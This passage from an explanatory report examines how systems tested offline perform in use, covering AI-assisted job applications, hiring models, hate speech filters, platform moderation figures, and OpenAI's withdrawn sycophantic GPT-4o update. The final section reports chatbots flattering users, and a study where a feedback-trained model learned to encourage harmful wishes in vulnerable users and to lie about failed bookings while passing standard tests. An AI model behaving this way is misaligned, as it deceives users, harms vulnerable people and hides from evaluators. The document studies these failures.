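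Cowgill's example of the second case is art, because trained artists can describe what they want from an image generator much better than other people can. The evidence from Freelancer.com points to the first case. Workers who had written the most tailored letters before the tool was available gained 27% less from it than those who had written the least tailored ones.

In the theory that Cui and colleagues use, AI improves every user's letter by the same amount, but letters still become less informative because employers don't know who used it. Only some workers have the tool, so a good letter could come from a good worker or from a worse one with AI. If everyone had the tool and gained equally, the gaps between letters would return.

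In a 2023 experiment by Cowgill's team, people with experience in either data science or consulting wrote pitches for both kinds of job, then revised them with ChatGPT. The team told recruiters which applicants had access to ChatGPT. Even so, recruiters were 4% to 9% less accurate at identifying who had real experience when they read the AI-assisted pitches, because ChatGPT improved weak pitches a lot and strong ones only a little.

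Fradkin objects that the size of the effect means little for actual hiring because the participants were paid survey-takers instead of real job seekers. Cowgill accepts that the experiment is a proof of concept. Language models have also improved greatly since 2023, which could have changed how much strong and weak applicants each gain from using them.

One suggestion from the interview is to set tasks on which even good applicants score well below the maximum. If most good applicants score close to the maximum, AI can only help the weak ones catch up. A long data analysis, for example, leaves more room for an expert to do better with AI than a novice can, at least until AI can do the whole task well by itself.

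Help with spelling and grammar may do less damage. Cui and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wiles and colleagues, in which a tool that gave this help got more workers hired without making employers less satisfied. A grammar tool leaves tailoring, the informative part of the proposal, to the applicant, which fits Galdin and Silbert's finding that before ChatGPT employers paid for tailoring but not detectably for general writing quality.

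### Screening models that keep learning

When the pool of applicants changes, an employer can retrain its screening model. How quickly the model then learns depends on which applicants it selects, because the employer finds out how good applicants are only if it interviews them, which is again the problem of selective labels.

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) used 88,666 applications to a large US company, for jobs in fields such as data science and financial analysis, to compare the company's recruiters with models that predict from a résumé whether an applicant would get and accept an offer if interviewed. They measured success by hiring yield, the share of interviewed applicants whom the company hired.

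A fixed model learns once from old records, in this case from 2016 and 2017, and never changes. Li and colleagues note that this is common practice, but they estimate no hiring yield for it. They instead tested a model that retrains after every 100 applicants, adding the results of the people it chose. A third model retrains in the same way but also gives applicants a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of hiring + 1.96 × uncertainty.

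The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose details are rare in the training data. An applicant with a common background, a predicted chance of 20% and an uncertainty of 2 points scores about 24. One with an unusual background, a predicted chance of 15% and an uncertainty of 8 points scores about 31 and gets the interview. This scoring method passes over some likely hires now to gather data on applicants with unusual backgrounds.

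| Who chose the interviewees | Hiring yield | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% (observed) | 9.4% |
| Updated model | 32% (estimated) | 4.2% |
| Updated model with uncertainty bonus | 27% (estimated) | 24.3% |

The models' yields are estimates because recruiters had turned away many of the applicants the models would have chosen. Li and colleagues estimated how those applicants would have done from the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters rejected people for good reasons that the data don't record. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the researchers could check for this by comparing stricter recruiters with more lenient ones. If recruiters had such reasons, the applicants picked by stricter recruiters should have been more likely to be hired, but they weren't.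 The company might not have had enough vacancies to hire three times as many people, in which case the practical gain would be fewer interviews for each job filled.

The bonus reduced hires by about five per 100 interviews over the 16 months of the test. The estimated gap had closed by the end, but the estimates were too noisy to support a firm conclusion about the trend.

The benefit of the bonus is easier to see when applicants change. Li and colleagues simulated a steady rise in the quality of Black applicants during 2018, until the company would have hired every one it interviewed. The quality of other groups stayed the same. They then used versions of each model from different dates to score the same group of people, who had applied in early 2019. A fixed model would have given those people the same scores at every date. The updated model eventually learned about the change, but slowly,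 because it selected few Black applicants for interviews. The model with the bonus learned much faster.

In the appendix to a 2024 draft, Li and colleagues repeat the exercise for other groups. The updated model quickly raised its predictions for white and Asian applicants when they improved, since it was already selecting many of them for interviews. When the quality of Black or Hispanic applicants fell instead, the model with the bonus soon lowered its predictions but kept selecting a few of them for interviews, so that any later improvement could be detected.

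These simulations change applicants' quality but not their résumés, whereas AI writing tools change the application but not the applicant's ability. Still, the same reasoning suggests that a retrained model would soon learn that tailored cover letters had lost their value, because it would select many people who sent them for interviews. It would be slower to identify good applicants who sent plain letters, because it would rarely select people who sent them.

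### Language models that read applications

Siddiq and Zhang cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that language models used to screen job applications favour résumés written by the same model. Siddiq and Zhang describe this as a new source of bias. An applicant who happens to use the same model as the employer could gain an advantage over someone with the same skills and experience.

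A test on résumés from before 2022 would not reveal whether a screener favors some AI models' writing, because people wrote nearly all of those résumés. Before launch, an employer could have several AI models write a résumé for the same person and check whether the screener gives each version about the same score. Any large difference would come from the writing, since the qualifications are identical.

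A similar bias could affect the Freelancer.com research, since Galdin and Silbert used a language model to grade the proposals. AI-written proposals scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT, and some of that difference could come from the model's bias. But the central finding doesn't depend on the model's scores. Galdin and Silbert found the same pattern between effort and tailoring with three simpler measures of how closely a proposal matches the job post. Cui and colleagues, who only counted shared words, also found that tailoring had become a much weaker predictor of whom employers contacted.

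## Hate speech filters on test sets and on whole platforms

Social media companies use software to look for hateful posts among the hundreds of millions that people publish every day. Users can change their wording to get past these filters, much as job applicants changed their proposals once they had AI writing tools. But a filter can also do badly before anyone has adapted to it, because hateful posts are much rarer on a platform than in most test sets.

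### Precision, recall and prevalence

Recall is the share of hateful posts that a filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. Prevalence is the share of all posts that are hateful.

Suppose a filter flags 90% of hateful posts and 5% of other posts. Its developer tests it on 10,000 posts, of which 3,000 (30%) are hateful. The filter flags 2,700 hateful posts and 350 others, so its precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, is 2,700 / 3,050, or about 88%. The company then runs it on a platform where 0.1% of posts are hateful. Out of a million posts, it flags 900 of the 1,000 hateful ones and 49,950 of the rest. Its precision is now 900 / 50,850, or about 1.8%.

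With r for recall, f for the share of other posts wrongly flagged and p for prevalence, the formula is

precision = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)].

The filter tells the two kinds of post apart equally well in both places, so its AUC is the same, and only the prevalence p has changed. A developer who knows p for the platform can therefore calculate this drop before release, which isn't possible for most of the gaps in lending and hiring.

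For half of its flags on this platform to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of non-hateful posts. At that rate, it would make about six such errors on a test set with 7,000 non-hateful posts, too few to measure the rate well. A random sample of the platform's posts would give a more realistic test, but people would have to label about 500,000 posts to find 500 hateful ones. Researchers usually collect posts that are likely to be hateful instead, for instance by searching for abusive words.

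### A random sample of one day on Twitter

The calculation assumes that the filter makes errors at the same rate on the platform as in the test. To see how detectors perform on ordinary posts, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (*HateDay*, 2024) drew a random sample from nearly all tweets posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022. They took 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and another 20,000 each from the United States, Nigeria, India and Kenya, where people tweet mainly in English. Three people labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided the final label. On average, 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

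The researchers scored publicly available detectors by average precision. Each detector ranks the posts from most to least suspicious. The precision at each hateful post is the share of posts up to and including that one that are hateful, and average precision is the mean of these values. If a list contains three hateful posts, in places 1, 4 and 10, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average is 60%. A detector that ranks posts at random scores about the same as the prevalence of hateful posts.

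Average precision across all models, languages and countries was 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of cases written to test detectors' known weaknesses. It was 40% on test sets from earlier academic research and 9.4% on the random sample. The results for Perspective, a widely used Google tool for scoring abusive comments, show how much the drop varied.

| Language | HateCheck | Academic test sets | Random sample of tweets |
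|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| German | 96.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| French | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Arabic | 89.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% |

Some of the drop occurs because average precision falls with prevalence even when a detector sorts posts equally well. But the French score barely fell, so a low score isn't inevitable when hate speech is rare. Results on the academic test sets also poorly predicted which languages would do well. Among these six, English scored highest on the academic sets and lowest on the random sample, though its exact rank there is uncertain because the English sample contained only about 80 hateful tweets.

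Offensive posts that attack no particular group caused many of the errors. They made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best detector for each language or country rated most hateful. Such posts share swear words and insults with hate speech and were 2.5 to 19 times as common. Detectors also flagged tweets that quoted hateful remarks to criticise them. The best detector for each language or country never reached both 50% precision and 50% recall at the same setting.

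The academic test sets also differed from real tweets in which groups the hate speech targeted. Attacks on political groups accounted for up to 66% of the hate speech in the German tweets, but few academic data sets include them. Across the twelve languages and countries, detectors tended to do better where the targets in academic data more closely matched those in real tweets, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of labelled data made no significant difference. Twelve cases can't establish a cause, but the result suggests that developers gain more from collecting examples that match the real targets than from collecting more of the usual ones.

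Platforms' own filters may do better than these, because platforms have private models and can use information that outsiders lack, such as a user's history and other users' reports.

### Language models as moderators

The language models in the HateDay study, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, were small, with 8 billion parameters each, and generally did worse than detectors trained specifically on hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same day's tweets, tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers gave it a definition of hate speech and asked for a yes or no on each tweet. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets only by wrongly flagging many others, so its precision was very low.

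The 2026 study put prevalence at 0.29%, less than half the earlier figure. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of hate speech. The new labels followed Twitter's own rules, which protected groups such as religions and nationalities, while the earlier labels also counted attacks on political groups. At 0.29% prevalence, a model that catches 90% of hateful tweets must wrongly flag fewer than about 1 in 380 other tweets for most of its flags to be right.

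GPT-5.1 may have been at a disadvantage because its instructions counted even "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate speech, while the human annotators looked for direct attacks and calls for violence. The annotators also disagreed with each other fairly often, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI and others have released stronger models since, and a model that follows a platform's rules more closely could raise precision a lot. But precision would still be hard to measure on tweets whose correct label is in dispute.

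Detectors are more useful for choosing which posts people should check. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best trained detectors rated most suspicious. On the platform in the first example, reviewers would read 32,000 of a million posts to find 500 of the 1,000 hateful ones, or about one in 64. If they picked at random, they would find about one in 1,000.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated this arrangement with the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, ranking tweets by how likely they seemed to be hateful and by early engagement (likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes). The moderators would have prevented about 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% in all eight languages would have cost an estimated 7.9% of the company's annual revenue. The estimate is low because engagement is uneven. Two thirds of hateful tweets got none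 in their first ten minutes, and the top 11% got four fifths of the engagement.

The simulation probably makes this look somewhat easier than it is, because it used the same ten minutes of engagement to rank the tweets and to measure success, whereas a real moderator can prevent only what happens after the review. But the researchers also made it look harder by assuming that three people would check every tweet, which is more than platforms usually require.

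### Users who change their wording

A filter's recall can fall over time because the people it targets respond to it. Instagram, for example, restricted hashtags used by communities that promote eating disorders, blocking searches for some tags and putting warnings on others. In *#thyghgapp*, Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million of these communities' posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that members had adopted altered spellings of the restricted tags.

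The altered tags gave people more content to view and engage with, according to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), a summary by Georgia Tech, the researchers' university. Posts under these tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community of people with eating disorders.

These comparisons cannot support the further claim in the university's headline that banning words makes the problem worse. The most committed members may have been the most willing to switch to new tags, and they may have been more unwell to begin with. To show that the restrictions caused harm, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared if Instagram had not restricted the tags. The data do show that counting only posts under the original tags would have made the restrictions look more effective than they were.

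*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that users later began to avoid hashtags and other textual clues that would link their posts to eating disorder communities. Such posts contain little text that a text-only filter could use to identify them, even if it handles unusual spellings well.

Both studies describe how users behaved, but neither measured a detector's accuracy before and after the change. An example shows the likely effect. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful posts in familiar wording and 20% of those in new wording. If 40% of harmful posts switch to the new wording, recall falls to 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20%, or 62%, but stays at 90% on the old test set. The platform also removes fewer posts, and could mistake this for a fall in harmful content. Testing the filter on a fresh random sample would reveal the lower recall, provided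 the people labelling the sample understood the new wording.

### Why most removals can come from software while most violations stay up

Platforms often publish the share of removed posts that their software found before any user reported them. For example, YouTube's software first detected 95% of the videos the company removed in the second quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Readers can easily mistake this share for recall, which is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the software finds.

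Suppose a platform has 1,000 hateful posts. Its software finds and removes 95 of them, and moderators remove 5 more after users report them. The software found 95% of the removed posts, but 900 of the 1,000 are still up. If users stop reporting posts, the software's share rises to 100% and 905 posts stay up.

To estimate the share of hate speech that a platform removes, someone has to find hateful posts independently of the platform's own system. Tonneau and colleagues collected a sample of tweets and checked five months later whether they were still online. About 80% of the hateful ones were. Some of the other 20% had been deleted by their users, and only 8.6% had disappeared because Twitter suspended the account. Hateful tweets were between 0.2 and 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than comparable tweets that weren't hateful, depending on which other factors the researchers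 controlled for. For scams the difference was 29 points, so Twitter was able to act against some kinds of content. Elon Musk bought the company during those five months, but the researchers attribute most of the result to the earlier management, whose moderators stayed for about the first month.

The researchers also cite leaked documents suggesting that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021.

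Platforms can learn what their filters miss by measuring prevalence. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, samples views of content and has reviewers label whether the content breaks its rules. The sample includes posts that no filter flagged and no user reported. Because Meta counts views instead of posts, a violating video affects the figure in proportion to its views. YouTube publishes a similar measure, the Violative View Rate.

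### YouTube without most of its reviewers

Normally, YouTube's software flags a video and a person decides whether it breaks the rules. In early 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic kept many reviewers at home. YouTube explains in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that it chose to let the software remove more videos by itself, rather than remove only what the remaining staff had time to check. It knew that this would take down some innocent videos. The change works as a natural experiment, in which an outside event alters one part of a system and observers can compare the results before and after.

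| | First quarter of 2020 | Second quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | 161,000 |

Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the removal counts, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the numbers of appeals and second-quarter reinstatements. The first-quarter reinstatements are 25% of 166,000. YouTube says removals more than doubled, but these counts show an increase of 87%. Removals more than tripled for suspected violent extremism and content that might harm children, two areas where the company had deliberately accepted lower accuracy.

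Users appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so the number of mistakes is uncertain. If the only mistakes were the 161,000 removals reversed on appeal, 1.4% of removals were wrong. If the other removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, YouTube removed about 5.7 million videos by mistake. The actual number is probably in between, because people whose videos broke the rules have less reason to appeal. YouTube had also stopped issuing strikes (formal penalties against a channel) for most removals without human review, which gave innocent users less reason to appeal too.

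The software had probably been making many such mistakes all along. YouTube says that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. Testing the software's own precision on real uploads would have predicted these errors, but a test that included the reviewers would have missed most of them. The comparison is imperfect because YouTube also began removing a wider range of videos when it removed the reviewers' check, and people may have uploaded different videos during lockdown. The removal counts also don't show whether viewers saw fewer harmful videos.

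### Meta's change of enforcement in 2025

In January 2025, Meta began to rely less on automated removal. It had estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, which would mean a precision of 80% to 90%. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company turned off some error-prone automated systems and raised the confidence others needed to remove a post. For less severe violations, it began to rely more on users' reports. It also loosened some of its rules on hateful speech and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States.

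Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half within a quarter and by more than 75% by the middle of the year. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put worldwide precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

A platform can reduce its mistakes by removing less. If it cuts its removals from 1,000 to 500 and precision stays at 85%, the number of mistakes falls from 150 to 75. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, raised this concern about Meta's figures. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision from samples of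 removed content. The measure can't resolve this concern because those samples contain none of the posts Meta missed.

The error rate also depends on whether mistakes are divided by removals or by all content. Meta says in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one in ten removals was wrong, and that these mistakes were less than one in 1,000 of all the content people produced. A rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion pieces of content.

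Prevalence is the better measure of what Meta missed, and the company reported that prevalence changed little in most areas. The main exception on Facebook was violent and graphic content.

| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
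| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the real world |

The third-quarter level and the later fall come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The share roughly tripled in eighteen months, but because the labelling changed, we can't tell how much more violent content people saw. Meta attributed the increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its effort to make fewer mistakes. This is the usual trade-off between precision and recall, since a filter that acts only at higher confidence will miss more violations.

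Evidence conflicts on whether hateful content increased. A Meta spokesman said its prevalence did not increase during 2025, according to *Watchdog* (2026), an AFP report in The Star. The same article covers a study of nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress, conducted by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. Hateful comments rose from 6,900 in the six months before the change to 30,000 in the six months after, and violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Social Media Today.

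Both could be right, because comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook, and a fourfold rise there would barely move a global average. Meta had also loosened its rules, so some posts that counted as violations in 2024 no longer did in 2025. The Center's figures also have weaknesses. They are counts, which can rise because people post more comments overall, and the later period covers the first months of a new presidency. Language models labelled the comments with about 79% accuracy, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. If about a fifth of the flagged comments were mistakes in both periods, the increase would still be fourfold.

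Another test suggests that relying on reports has limits. The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 150 accounts and 103 posts to Instagram for links to white supremacist networks, terrorist organisations or sellers of Nazi merchandise. Instagram removed 11 accounts and 8 posts, or 7.5% of the total, according to Jewish Insider's *Instagram fails to remove nearly all reported extremist content* (2026). Instagram didn't need a filter to find this content, but the result doesn't estimate recall for extremist content in general because the organisation chose the examples.

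Meta is now giving more of this work to language models. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that Meta's AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Those results are for a different kind of content and don't show how well the systems find hate speech in a random sample of posts. Prevalence figures do give some evidence of an effect across the platform. The share of Facebook views that were of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to language models.

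That fall coincided with another change in measurement. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence as well, and that its next reports would reflect this. If similar models remove posts and label the samples, a post that both miss will stay up and go uncounted. Meta could check for this by having people label part of the same sample without seeing the model's labels.

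## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, partly on whether users liked its replies, and then tested it partly on the same thing. It did well in tests before release, but within four days OpenAI was withdrawing it for sycophancy, a tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of the truth or their own good. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the chatbot answered that it "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

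### The checks and the decision to launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked its updates. Offline evaluations scored a new model on stored tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also did a "vibe check", talking to the model to see how it behaved. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which replies they preferred side by side, and how they used the chatbot.

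The offline evaluations of the April update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that these users were also more likely to come back every day.

OpenAI writes that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, though its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model anyway because its results with users were good.

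The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's account does not include the rate of sycophantic replies before or after the update, so it is unknown how large the gap was between test and use.

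Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the restored March version was also too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it. A test that compared the April update only with the March version could have shown that sycophancy had increased, but not whether the March level was already too high.

### How ratings became a training signal

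In the last stage of training, a language model writes replies to many prompts, and reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 5 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering reply 2 extra points. Any one change leaves the honest reply 3 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering reply 1 point ahead, so training now favours it.

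The combination of changes helps explain why the model became sycophantic. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch but had no launch test for sycophancy, which helps explain why the offline evaluations did not show it.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. In an outside analysis, *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suggests that the new signal was too easy to exploit, so that training kept raising the score without improving replies. Lambert also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. Ratings cover only the replies that someone chose to rate, much as a lender's repayment records cover only approved applicants.

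Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had demonstrated the danger of such a feedback loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Simulated users rated its replies, and the researchers trained the model on the ratings, then repeated the process with the new model. In therapy-style chats, it learned to encourage harmful wishes, such as using drugs, when the user would reward it for doing so. In travel-booking chats, it learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error.

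The model still learned such behaviour when only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy chats would reward it. It identified those users from their background details and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. If a model misbehaves only with certain users, adding more test prompts won't reveal the problem unless some of them contain the details that identify those users.

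This experiment made vulnerable users fairly easy to recognise, since their descriptions implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The April update's flattery was much less hidden. Users complained about it right away, so even a simple sycophancy test would probably have detected it.

### Why a larger A/B test would not have helped

The A/B test compared how much users approved of the old and new versions. The measured difference has three parts:

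difference in approval = effect of usefulness + effect of flattery + chance.

Adding users to the test reduces only the random error. Suppose the new version is less useful, which lowers its thumbs-up rate by 1 percentage point, but its flattery raises the rate by 3 points. The rate goes from 80% to 82%. With 10,000 rated replies for each version, the margin of error for the difference is about 1.1 points either way. With a million for each, it is about 0.1 points. The larger test makes OpenAI more confident, correctly, that users prefer the new version, but it doesn't separate the effect of usefulness from that of flattery.

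*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that flattery raises approval, from three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. Those who got the affirming version were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. An A/B test based on ratings and return visits would have favoured the affirming version.

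The researchers recorded what participants said straight after the chat but didn't check whether participants later made up with the other person. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism.

The pattern also appears among users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a person's beliefs or value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got a thumbs-up more often than average. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample.

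The same measures of approval can also make a corrected model look worse. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less, and some complained that it was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

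A more useful A/B test would measure something that flattery doesn't improve, such as how often the chatbot endorses a plan that independent readers consider harmful. It would also need far more users to detect rare harms.

### Personal advice as a new use

OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier. This distribution shift made the model's flattery more serious, because overpraising a plan to cut off one's family could do much more harm than overpraising a poem. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a rare kind of conversation involved many people.

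OpenAI could have tested for flattery without live users. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models affirmed what the poster had done in 51% of cases. The forum's verdict is only one standard of good behaviour, but a developer could run the same posts through each new version of a model and see whether the rate goes up.

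Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release.

### Safeguards in long conversations

A test made of single questions would have detected much of the April update's flattery, but some failures appear only after many messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its safety rules many messages later. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced changes to help ChatGPT detect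 risks that emerge over time.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Conversations tended to go on much longer after the user or the chatbot had expressed romantic interest or friendship.

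These logs can't show that sycophancy caused the delusions. The researchers had no comparison group and kept only logs that contained delusional thinking, so chatbots may have been just as sycophantic with people who came to no harm. Long conversations could also be a result of delusions rather than a cause.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that sycophancy can mislead even a person who updates their beliefs perfectly rationally. To take a simpler example than the paper's, suppose a user thinks their theory has a 10% chance of being right, and believes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. If they treat each agreement as new evidence, each one doubles the odds that the theory is right, and five raise them from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of about 78%. But if the chatbot would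 have agreed with any theory, those five replies provided no evidence.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, though the groups overlap.

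OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed descriptions of the signs, having outside mental health experts review them, and using a detection system to look for the signs in a sample of real conversations. The system has the same difficulty as a hate speech filter, because the conversations it looks for are rare. Suppose 300 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else will flag 270 people correctly and about 400 by mistake. The estimate would then be 670 in a million, or about 0.07%, when the true figure is 0.03%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives and that its estimates may change materially, but it does not explain how far it corrected for the false positives.

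Even accurate counts would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition. Some people have psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and some of them will talk to ChatGPT about it. The counts would not distinguish them from people who became ill because of ChatGPT. A low count would not show that ChatGPT is harmless either, because ChatGPT could make existing illnesses worse without raising the count. To find out whether one version of the model does more harm than another, OpenAI would have to assign versions at random and compare how users fare afterwards.

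In the same post, OpenAI compares test results with estimates from real use. It used automated grading to test GPT-5, before and after an update, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. It also estimated how much less often the updated model broke OpenAI's guidelines in real conversations.

| Area | Failures in the test, before and after | Reduction in the test | Reduction in real conversations |
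|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% to 3% | 94% | About 80% |

The test correctly predicted large improvements in all three areas, though it overstated two of them. Its failure rates are a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. The estimates for real conversations depend on OpenAI's own detection and grading. They may also include the effect of other safeguards introduced around the same time, such as switching sensitive conversations to safer models.

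### How newer models hold up over many turns

Researchers have since built tests that put pressure on a model over a whole conversation. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced one with 500 conversations of five turns each. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays a user who is sure of something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The simulated user answers each of the tested model's replies with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. The tested model fails if it states the false belief as a general truth. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model had failed by the fifth turn and by the last turn.

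| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
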